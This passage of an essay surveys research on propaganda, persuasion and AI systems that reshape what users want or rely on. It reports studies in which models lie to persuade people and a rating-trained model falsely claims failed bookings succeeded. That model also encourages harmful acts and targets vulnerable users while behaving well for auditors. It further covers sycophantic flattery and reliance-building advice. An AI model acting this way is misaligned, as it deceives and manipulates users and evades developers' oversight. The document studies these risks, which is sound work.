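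When information does get through, a government can also bury it under posts of its own. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that China's censors left a good deal of criticism online and concentrated on posts that might bring people together to act. In a 2017 study, they used leaked emails from a local propaganda office in southern China to examine what government employees posted while pretending to be ordinary users. The posts mostly avoided controversy and praised China, its history and its heroes, although the researchers had expected them to argue with critics. They came in bursts when protest seemed likely.

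Changing the subject has an advantage over replying to a complaint, because a reply keeps the complaint in view. It also avoids blocking pages, which can prompt people to look for a VPN. An AI system that chose what each person saw could do the same by controlling which topics appeared, without anyone writing a post. King and his colleagues documented what the government's employees wrote, but they didn't measure whether it distracted readers. The leaked emails also came from a single district, so their conclusions about the rest of the country depend on how typical that district was.

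## How far persuasion and upbringing can change people

Censorship and distraction keep people from learning certain things or dwelling on them, but a ruler may also try to change what people think. Election campaigns offer some of the best evidence of how hard that is with adults, because researchers can randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts and compare them with the rest.

### Campaigns that change few votes

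Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had on average no effect on which candidate people chose in American general elections. They then ran nine experiments of their own, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold and again showed an average effect of zero. Campaigns do change some minds for a while, but Kalla and Broockman, as quoted by Coppock and colleagues, concluded that by election day "any early persuasion has decayed" and that persuasion close to the vote reliably fails.

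Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured how online advertisements, shown more than 1.1 million times, affected the Democratic share of the vote in each precinct, and found a small effect. Experiments on dozens of television advertisements from the 2016 presidential race also found small effects.

In one exception, the campaigning organisation Working America ran small experiments early in a race to find out which kinds of voters its canvassers could persuade, and those voters stayed persuadable until election day. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing targets by polling and intuition. Persuasion may therefore work better for someone who can test it on the population, and a government with detailed data on its citizens could do that continuously.

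A general election is also a hard test of persuasion, because both parties advertise, most voters have known them for years, and anyone who hears one side's case soon hears the other's. A ruler with no opponents would still face people's old loyalties, but nobody would argue the other side.

### What an AI model can do in ten minutes

An AI model can argue with people individually and respond to each person's own reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, then argued against it for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. Belief fell by about 20%. In the first of the two experiments, participants' belief had not significantly recovered after 10 days or two months.

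*Science*, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. These cover 2,044 believers and still show a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

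The same technique can spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories to 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. When allowed to lie, the models raised belief substantially as well as lowering it. Later corrections reversed the increase, so a ruler who spread such a lie would have to keep others from correcting it.

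Shifts in political opinion fade faster than the conspiracy study would suggest. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Conversation moved opinions 41 to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42% of the shift remained. The models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on a 100-point scale, but *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which messages written for a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

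*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The models moved opinions by about 14 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the debaters and 4.7 for members of the public. None of the human persuaders reliably beat the models. The models also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, measured against a control group that had chatted about something else.

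The models seem to have won by writing more. They wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers made a model write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded participants about as well as accurate ones, and hardly affected whether they thought their partner had made things up.

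In September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations, the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again. The models' effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. The charity conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. These experiments show that a conversation can shift opinion substantially, but that most of the shift later disappears. They don't show what happens to someone who has such conversations every week.

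### How small shifts add up

Simple arithmetic helps here. Suppose a government's messages move opinion by p points in each period, and a share r of any shift survives into the next period. The shift grows until the amount that fades each period, (1 − r) times the shift, equals the p points that the messages add. It therefore settles at

shift = p / (1 − r)

Suppose messages shift people's views by 2 points each period. If half of the accumulated shift survives each period, the total settles at 2 ÷ 0.5, or 4 points. If nine-tenths survives, the same messages produce a total of 2 ÷ 0.1, or 20 points, which is five times as large because people forget less.

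If the messages stop, five periods later the first population keeps 4 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.1 points, and the second keeps 20 × 0.9⁵, or about 12 points. In the second population, a government that lost control of broadcasting for a few months would still have most of its advantage. But after 22 periods without messages, even that population would keep less than 2 points. So messages alone can hold opinion in place permanently only if they never stop for long, and how long a gap the ruler can allow depends on how much people retain each period.

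The AI experiments suggest rough values. If 40% of a shift survives each month, a monthly conversation that produces a 10-point shift each time would lead to a total shift that settles at 10 ÷ 0.6, or about 17 points, which is not much more than a single conversation achieves. But at that rate only about 0.01% of a shift would remain after ten months, and the 2026 follow-up found about 14% after a similar time. Retaining 14% after ten months at a constant rate means keeping about 82% each month, and the total shift would then settle at more than 50 points. The two studies used different models and methods, but the most likely explanation is that most of the change fades quickly and a small part lasts. The estimates of the total shift differ so much because they depend on how that lasting part accumulates over repeated conversations.

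The calculation also assumes that the tenth conversation moves people as much as the first. This is doubtful, because the model will repeat itself and people who already agree have less room to move. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides some of the data needed to check. It assigned people to discuss one fixed topic with the same AI model over four weeks and recorded more than 30,000 turns of conversation.

If a rival also moves opinion by 2 points a period in the other direction, the two cancel out and the shift settles at zero, however much people retain, which may be roughly what happens in American general elections. A ruler therefore gains more from silencing a rival than from making slightly better arguments. People can also keep seeking out messages from sources other than the ruler, as Beijing students did once they got used to reading foreign news.

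### Total environments

A ruler who controlled everything people saw and heard could expose them to persuasion almost continuously. Some religious movements and prison camps have come close to this with limited numbers of people, and critics have said they could remake a person's mind.

The Unification Church, founded in Korea by Sun Myung Moon, ran residential workshops in Western countries during the 1970s, and newspapers and worried parents accused it of brainwashing the young people who attended. The British sociologist Eileen Barker studied the movement for years, living in its centres, interviewing members and tracing what became of workshop guests. She reported in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) that the great majority of guests never joined, and that most who did left of their own accord within a few years. Since guests heard the same lectures and met the same intense friendliness,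 the setting alone couldn't explain who joined. Barker thought that recruits were already looking for something the movement offered, such as a purpose and a close community, and that those who seemed most easily led rarely became lasting members.

Unlike Barker's subjects, Allied prisoners in the Korean War could not leave. In camps run by the Chinese army, guards separated officers from their men, made prisoners attend lectures and discussion groups, controlled their mail and rewarded those who cooperated. Many prisoners signed petitions or informed on each other, and the American public feared that the Chinese had found a way to control minds. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed returning prisoners in 1953, concluded that the programme had produced much collaboration but few real converts. Of several thousand surviving American prisoners, 21 refused to go home, and most of them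 later returned to the United States.

On the other side, about two-thirds of the Chinese soldiers whom United Nations forces had captured refused to return to China and went to Taiwan. Many of them had served in the Nationalist army before the Communists took them into their own army, and anti-communist prisoners beat and sometimes killed men who said they wanted to go home, so this may not have been a mass conversion.

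Both cases suggest that pressure from every side changes what people do much faster than what they believe. Neither closely resembles managed contentment, though. The prisoners were hungry and knew that their captors were enemies, so they had reason to distrust the lectures. The Church's recruits had families outside and memories of another life, so a member who lost faith had somewhere to go. People whom a ruler had kept comfortable since birth would have neither that reason for distrust nor another life to return to.

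### People raised inside

Governments that want to change a population's opinions focus on the young partly because the young eventually replace the old. This process, which demographers call generational replacement, can change the average opinion without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that adult life runs from 18 to 78 and that every age group is the same size, so one adult in sixty is replaced each year. If new schoolbooks shift pupils' opinions by 12 points and have no effect on adults, the average adult opinion moves by 0.2 points a year once those pupils start to come of age. The shift reaches 6 points after 30 years and the full 12 only after 60, so schooling suits rulers who expect to stay in power for a long time.

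The division of Germany allowed a test of how long the effects of such an upbringing last, because the country was split into occupation zones in 1945 and its two halves then lived under different economic systems for about four decades. *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) compared survey answers from both parts after reunification about whether the state or the private sector should be responsible for people's financial security. East Germans favoured the state more, and economic incentives, such as how much each person stood to gain from public spending, did not fully explain the difference. It was strongest among older people, who had spent longer under communism. The two populations were becoming more alike, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that this would take one to two generations to finish.

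*Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) found that East Germans still wanted more redistribution than West Germans 27 years after reunification, and that the gap was closing more and more slowly. This slowing is what one would expect if a fixed share of the remaining gap closed each year. East and West Germans born after reunification also differed, which suggests that parents passed on preferences that schools and government no longer promoted. A ruler who shapes people's preferences may therefore be able to rely on parents to pass some of them on for a while.

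Communism may not explain the whole gap. The economists Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann argued in 2020 that the two regions already differed before 1945, for example in the size of the working class, and that many of the people least happy with communism left before the Berlin Wall went up. The stronger effect among older people fits the idea that time under the regime mattered, but people who stayed in the East for decades may also have differed from those who left.

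Even if East Germans' views about what a government owes its people came entirely from their communist upbringing, that upbringing won the regime little loyalty. When they voted freely in March 1990, only about one in six chose the former ruling party.

China offers a more direct test of whether schoolbooks change attitudes. Between 2004 and 2010 the government introduced new politics textbooks for senior high schools, one group of provinces after another, so students of nearly the same age used different books depending on where they lived. For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni and four colleagues surveyed students at Peking University and compared those who had used the new books with those who had just missed them. The books had often changed attitudes in the direction set out in official documents. Students who had used them thought better of China's system of government,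 had different views about what democracy means and were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence that the books changed behaviour was mixed.

These were some of the country's most academically successful students, so they may have absorbed the textbooks more thoroughly than others would, or been better at recognising the expected answer. Chen and Yang's Beijing experiment began in 2015, so most of its students must also have used the new textbooks, yet reading foreign news lowered their trust in the government. In both cases, students tended to believe what they had read, so the effect of the textbooks may last only while they have no better-informed source to read.

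### Are the raised easier to hold than the converted?

La Boétie thought so, and there are good reasons to agree with him. A convert remembers their earlier beliefs and usually has old friends who still hold them. Someone raised in a system has no earlier beliefs to drift back to, and the people around them keep confirming the ones they have. In the calculation above, they therefore have higher retention and almost constant exposure.

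The Amish are a Christian community in North America that limits its use of modern technology. A large majority of their children choose to join the church as adults, even though they grow up within sight of ordinary American towns, whereas most of Barker's converts soon left. But Amish parents usually end their children's schooling at about 14, and adults who leave after baptism can lose contact with their families. Both make leaving harder, so we can't assume that belief alone keeps people in.

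People who grew up in East Germany kept some of its assumptions for decades but gave up the regime within months. The evidence therefore supports a limited version of La Boétie's claim. Upbringing is better than conversion at instilling lasting assumptions that people have little reason to question, but it protects rulers much less once people can see a working alternative. Nobody has studied a large modern society where no alternative was visible.

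### Opinions and basic desires

Most of the experiments measured answers to questions about policy, politicians or historical events. A person can change her mind about housing or immigration without changing what she wants from life. To remove people's wish for power, a ruler would have to weaken desires that underlie many opinions, such as the desire for respect or for some control over one's own affairs.

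Two experiments found somewhat deeper changes, in people's habits of judgement. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested conversations with AI models set up to reason from either moral duties or overall consequences. Two weeks later, participants still leaned further towards their model's way of reasoning than they had before, although the effect had partly faded among those who talked to the duty-based model. The groups had only about 60 people each. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a larger experiment with 400 people, found that conversations with an AI model made people more willing to admit that they might be wrong, and that this change had not faded after 14 days. Two weeks is a short time, though, and neither experiment tried to make people care less about being respected or running their own lives.

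The psychologist Robbie Sutton similarly distinguished conspiracy theories from the longings behind them. Most participants in the 2024 experiments still believed their theory afterwards. In the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, Sutton said that the longings remain, and he compared the theories to junk food, which leaves people hungry. If he is right, someone who loses one belief may look for another that meets the same need.

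Israel's kibbutzim, farming communities that shared property, tried to change basic desires through upbringing. Their founders wanted to loosen the ties of the private family, so in many kibbutzim children slept in shared children's houses and trained nurses did much of the daily care. The American anthropologist Melford Spiro, who studied one kibbutz in 1951 and returned in 1975, found that women who had grown up this way wanted more time with their own children than the founders had thought right. Over the following years the kibbutzim moved children back to their parents' homes. Members could see other Israeli families living differently, so the kibbutzim weren't a closed system, but their history is still evidence against the idea that a consistent childhood can simply give people new desires.

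Rulers may not need to remove people's desires for status and control if they can redirect them. Someone who wants status can seek it in a game with rankings, a workplace with titles or a religious order without threatening the government. AI systems might redirect desires without any instruction from a ruler, if they change what their users want as a side effect of pleasing them. The desire for control is harder to satisfy this way, at least for people who notice that the things they control don't matter.

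In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people resist influence when it works against their interests. He reasons that if listeners had usually lost out by believing others, they would have evolved to stop listening. Since people still rely on each other's words, they must have ways of filtering them, such as comparing a claim with what they already know, weighing the reasons for it, and asking whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests. Mercier thinks mass propaganda has mostly failed when it asked people to believe something new and costly. One of his examples is Nazi radio, which increased hostility to Jews where antisemitism was already strong but did little, or even backfired, where it was weak.

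The average effect of zero in Kalla and Broockman's experiments supports Mercier, and so does the evidence from the prisoners in Korea. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues accept that strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones, which may partly explain why mass persuasion is so hard. But AI models can produce strong-looking arguments for false claims, and participants in the 2026 debating experiments couldn't tell which claims were inaccurate. Mercier could answer that being wrong about a policy had little consequence for these participants. No experiment has tried to persuade people to give up something they depend on.

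The main weakness of Mercier's argument, when applied to managed contentment, is that people are hardest to fool where a mistake would hurt them personally. Each citizen has only a tiny share of control over the country, and someone who wrongly believes the country is in good hands will be no worse off tomorrow. So people might be careful about their money and their children yet accept, without much thought, a false account of who governs them and why.

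## AI systems that change what their users want

Unlike a propaganda office, an AI system trained to satisfy people isn't trying to spread a particular opinion, but its training may still reward it for changing what they want. Developers often train AI models on ratings from users or paid reviewers, and a rating depends both on what people get and on what they hoped for. A system can therefore earn better ratings by improving people's lives or by changing people so that they are satisfied with less. A developer who looks only at the ratings can't tell which has happened, and a population could become easier to satisfy without any ruler intending it.

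### One rating, two ways to raise it

Suppose a city manages its housing through an AI assistant, and tenants rate their housing each month from 0 to 10. Ines gives hers a 5 because repairs take two weeks and she thinks tenants should have a say in how the building spends its money. If the assistant cut repairs to two days, she would raise her rating only to 6, since she would still have no say. The assistant could instead leave repairs at two weeks and lower her aspirations. Whenever she mentions the budget, it says that budgets are tedious and that few people come to tenants' meetings, then suggests a film. After a year she no longer cares who controls the money, and she rates her housing 8.

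Which course served her better depends on which of her preferences we use to judge.

| Judged by | Faster repairs | Lowered aspirations |
|---|---|---|
| The rating she gives at the time | 6 | 8 |
| What she wanted at the start | 6 | 5 |
| What she wants after a year of steering | 9 | 8 |
| What she would want if she knew all the facts | 6 | 4 |

The steering achieved nothing by Ines's original wishes, because the building is the same as before. Slow repairs are still a nuisance by her later wishes, and she would have given quick ones a 9. So she would have preferred faster repairs both before and after the change. Lowering her aspirations looks better only in the top row, which compares ratings given under two different sets of wishes.

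The case would be harder if the assistant had also persuaded her that workmen in the building were an intrusion. Her earlier and later wishes about the repairs would then conflict, and we might turn to her considered preferences, the ones she would hold if she knew the facts and how her wishes had changed. The table is based on the assumption that she would learn of buildings where tenants control the budget and pay less rent, and would resent the steering. But if she had gone to several tenants' meetings and found them dull, her considered preferences might match her later wishes, though the rating would be 8 in both cases.

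### Eight ways to choose whose wishes count

AI researchers usually model a person's preferences as a single fixed reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) instead used a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person could be in. A state of mind includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each action the system takes may change the person's state of mind as well as the world, so the system can change the reward function used to judge the outcome. If no plan is best by every reward function the person could come to have, they call the situation normatively ambiguous.

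In one example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this at −100, but once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he scores each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them gets a positive total after three exposures, so if it plans that far ahead, it will convert him. His original self would have wanted it never to show him such theories, even if he had come to like them.

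The same numbers could describe a child who hates her first piano lesson and later loves to play. Carroll and colleagues point out that retelling an example this way can make the influence look desirable without changing the mathematics. A formula that uses only the numbers therefore can't always separate good influence from bad.

They compared eight rules for deciding whose judgement a system should serve.

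| Rule | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so almost any influence can pay |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | People stay tied to old wishes, and may be miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have reached without the system | The system can't help people improve their wishes, and may still distort them |
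| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must leave their wishes to develop as they would have anyway | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's about the next step only | Some harmful influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designers treat as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it may still change the person |
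| Unambiguous benefit | Every state of mind the person could reach, each of which must find the plan at least as good as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

Serving people's initial wishes can fail badly as a way to protect them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his first ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Likewise, if Bob believed in conspiracies when the system learned his wishes, it would keep him a believer, and would convert him again if he recovered. Asking him again from time to time wouldn't necessarily help, because a believer would ask to stay one. A government that consulted its citizens every year and did exactly what they asked could have the same problem if its systems had also shaped their answers.

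Whether a system steers its users also depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose the assistant's steering annoys Ines at first, so that she gives monthly ratings of 4 for six months and 8 after that. Over a year her ratings would add up to 72, the same as twelve months at 6 with faster repairs. Over any longer period, steering would give the higher total. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple case with two states of mind, where people can't return to the first. If people give higher ratings on average after the change, a system that adds up ratings over a long enough period will cause it.

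A shorter planning period removes that incentive but can create others. Clickbait gets attention immediately and loses trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will use it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning period is safe in general.

In their model, the system is given every reward function a person might have and what would produce each one. Real systems would have to guess, which makes the problem worse. The model also can't directly represent a wish about one's own wishes, such as Ines's wish that nobody steer her. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another without settling whose past or future self should count. This comparison is somewhat reassuring, but a friend hasn't usually tested thousands of remarks on other people to find out which one lowers expectations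 most.

### What models learn from a thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on ratings produces such behaviour in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small Meta model that had already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other AI models playing the users.

Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rewarded encouragement. In another setting, users asked it to book tickets and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, and also to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. This is a small version of what happened to Ines, because the model couldn't supply the trip and learned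 to discourage the user from wanting it.

The model also learned which users to manipulate. When only 2% of the simulated users in therapy-like conversations would reward harmful advice, it identified them from their background descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. A developer who sampled conversations at random would mostly see good behaviour. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also mostly missed the change in its behaviour.

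Williams and colleagues tried mixing in ordinary safety training, which did little even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking setting the model being trained learned to stop lying and instead talk users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

The experiment had no human users, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase noticeably. Their results show that a model can learn to game ratings within a single conversation, but not that it would learn to change what someone wants over years.

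Something milder has happened with real users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the model had begun to flatter people excessively. The company later said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

### Handing over judgement in real conversations

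Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, has looked for similar patterns in its users' conversations. *Who's in Charge?*, by Anthropic researchers and two academic co-authors, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger model graded the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's grades were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. The researchers read summaries of groups of conversations, not the conversations themselves.

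They looked for three risks: that a conversation would leave users with false beliefs, lead them to hand over moral judgements, or lead them to hand over decisions that express their values, such as what to write to a partner. They mostly graded the potential for these harms, since a transcript seldom shows what a person values or does next.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, a conservative figure for a large chatbot according to the study, that would be about 76,000 a day. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

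Users usually asked for the help that put them at risk. They asked whether a partner was manipulative or what to text back, and Claude gave them a verdict or a finished message. Few pushed back. In 0.018% of all conversations, users appeared to have already acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Some immediately regretted sending messages it had drafted, and one summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me". In another 0.048%, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and most of them expressed no regret.

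The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risks rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within those topics. The researchers couldn't identify the cause. New Claude models came out at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to confide. Or, as the models made fewer ordinary mistakes, people may have had less reason to rate routine conversations, which would make personal ones a larger share of the sample.

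Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe risks than to the average conversation. Approval was much lower when users had acted on the advice and regretted it, but above average when they had come to believe something false. Ratings therefore reflect the harms that people notice, and a change in what someone wants may be among the hardest to notice.

The study also tested whether training would reinforce the pattern. Developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people will like, then use its scores to train the assistant. When researchers used such a model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, the share of disempowering answers changed little. The preference model had learned to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so its scores reflected more than users' approval. This result is more reassuring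 than those of Williams and colleagues, but it also means ordinary training did little to reduce the problem.

The researchers stress that other assistants may differ, that their graders make mistakes, and that they studied single conversations rather than following people over time. The last limit matters most here, because someone who asks Claude about every decision for two years may come to want different things, and no single conversation would show the change.

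### Missing a companion

Some people have long relationships with AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who treated Claude as a spouse or soulmate, agreed on an anniversary with it, and kept a file of shared memories to paste into each new conversation. In more than half of the severe cases in one group, users said the relationship was real and not role play. But across all conversations with moderate or severe attachment, Claude's most common role was as a substitute for a therapist.

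Randomised trials are the best way to find out what such relationships do to people. The same study cites two from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, and reports that neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people readily followed an AI model's personal advice but were no better off. A 2025 study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT reported more signs of dependence. But people largely chose how much to use it, so those who were already lonely may have used it more.

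In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model, GPT-5. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend or a partner. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Users protested again when it withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The protests could mean that GPT-4o had shaped what its users wanted, or just that it had served them well. People also protest when a city closes a library. GPT-4o's history of flattery is a reason to suspect the first, but someone with few friends may have good reasons to value a patient listener, even knowing that it flatters.

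Comparing what people wanted before and after they started using a companion would give better evidence. If users gave up hope of making friends only after months with a companion, that would look like Ines's lowered aspirations. If they had given up long before, the companion was probably meeting a need that nobody else met. Researchers could also pay randomly chosen users to stop using their companions. A team led by the economist Hunt Allcott did this with Facebook in 2018, and people who left it for several weeks were slightly happier and used it less afterwards. A similar result for AI companions would suggest that people had been defending a habit, though people also get used to losing good things.

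Whatever caused the protests, they also matter for whether humans could recover lost power. Users still had some leverage because OpenAI wanted to keep them as customers, and they used it to get back GPT-4o, a system they depended on. If people felt the same way about the systems that governed them, they might resist attempts to return power to humans.

### Advice that people stop checking

People can also lose control to an adviser while wanting the same things as before. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of someone who uses an AI assistant for driving directions. It is usually right, so he stops checking, and a year later he still wants to go to the same places but couldn't find the way alone.

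In the model, ε is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. With probability ε the person does what the adviser says, and otherwise what they would have done anyway. Each message can change ε:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η measures how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ measures how quickly reliance fades without it. The adviser earns approval, and Oberman assumes that people who already rely on it second-guess it less and so approve more. A plainly helpful answer earns the most approval in the current round, while a message designed to build reliance is slightly less useful and earns less, but raises approval in every later round.

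Building reliance benefits the adviser only if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's numerical example, a reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 points and raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 points in each later round. Points count for 5% less with each round of delay. In a session of 15 rounds, a message in the first round adds about 0.097 points over the remaining 14, slightly less than it loses. In a session of 16 rounds, it adds about 0.102. The best strategy for the same adviser is therefore to give only plain answers in the shorter session and to start building reliance in the longer one. With no limit on the session, the adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds and stop when the person followed its advice about 47% of the time.

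A single check before release can't stop an AI system from making its users more reliant on it over time. The test Oberman considers checks whether any one message could move a person further than their current reliance allows. No message can, so every message passes while reliance grows. A fixed limit on reliance would cap how much more control a person could lose, but a system below the limit would still gain by increasing reliance. Erasing the system's memory often enough would remove that incentive, but also the continuity that makes an assistant useful. Neither measure would undo decisions the person had already made on the system's advice.

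This result is mathematical, and nobody has measured ε for a real person. Anthropic found higher approval for risky conversations, which fits the assumption that reliance raises approval but doesn't establish it. Oberman's model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, and it doesn't cover changes in what people want. The model by Carroll and colleagues complements it by including such changes. In their model, Ines might stop wanting a say in the budget, while in Oberman's she still wants one and gets a vote but lets the assistant fill in her ballot.

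### When people want to defer

*Who's in Charge?* suggests that the higher approval might reflect a "robust human desire to defer". The study treats deference as disempowering only when it leaves people with false beliefs or makes them act against their own values, since children rightly defer to parents and adults sometimes choose relationships in which someone else decides. A patient who lets a good doctor choose her treatment, for example, is getting what she wants.

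Oberman's measure of lost power partly allows for this. It adds up the harm from past steering and the control a person can no longer be sure of, then subtracts a credit for help the adviser actually gives. A person who relies heavily on a good adviser can still end up better off by their own original standards. But the credit lasts only as long as the adviser stays good, which the person can't ensure.

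The reply succeeds only if the wish to defer is the person's own. That is more likely if they had the wish before they began using the adviser, if they keep it after learning about the adviser's mistakes, and if they can stop deferring when they choose. A wish that grew out of months of flattering conversation is less likely to be their own, because an adviser trained on approval would have produced it whether or not the advice was good.

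A wish that is reasonable for one person may also be unreasonable when everyone shares it. A patient can safely trust her doctor partly because colleagues review the doctor's work and other patients complain or go elsewhere. If nearly everyone followed the same AI adviser, few people would be left who had tried anything else and could warn the others if its advice got worse.

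## Losing the skills that self-rule requires

People who follow the same adviser for long enough may become unable to manage without it, even if they want to. Deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice or because newcomers never learn it, can happen to a person, a craft or a whole people. Suppose a town hands its waterworks to an automated system. After ten years, an engineer who used to set the valves by hand is slow and makes mistakes, but some practice would bring most of her ability back. If she and her colleagues retire without training anyone, the town still has the manuals, but nobody knows which pages are wrong. If the residents have also stopped holding meetings, reading accounts and choosing negotiators, they may be unable to hire new engineers, or even to agree that they need any.

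Nearly all the research on AI and deskilling concerns individuals, and it covers minutes or months.

### When the assistant disappears

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey during the 2023–24 school year. After a maths lesson, one group practised with a version of GPT-4 much like ordinary ChatGPT, another with a version that gave hints but not answers, and a third without AI. Compared with the group without AI, practice grades were 48% higher with the ordinary version and 127% higher with the one that gave hints. When the students then took a test without AI, those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The version that gave hints largely avoided this harm.

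GPT-4's mistakes may explain part of the result. PsyPost reports that most students with the ordinary version simply asked for the answer, and that the answer was right only 51% of the time. Liu, Christian and colleagues avoided this problem in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) by giving a newer model, GPT-5, the correct solutions in advance. They recruited American adults online, let some of them use the assistant on 12 fraction problems, then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more. People who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

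The screening in that experiment was faulty. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with AI could pass by copying, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. A second experiment screened everyone with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank, with people who had used AI getting 71% right and the others 77%. The AI group skipped 10% and the others 7%, a difference that could have been due to chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI got 76% right, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped more questions.

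The AI users in Liu and colleagues' experiment had probably missed some practice, not lost a skill they already had. People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, and the comparison group had just worked through a dozen problems, seeing the solution whenever they were wrong. Pay didn't depend on right answers, so participants also lost no money by skipping problems. The researchers tested people only right after the session, and they say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or builds up with daily use.

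Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, and they did test people again later. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it right afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. On average, they spent a little less of their time writing and more of it reading. But students who had the AI write for them lost their advantage in essay quality when they had to write alone a week later.

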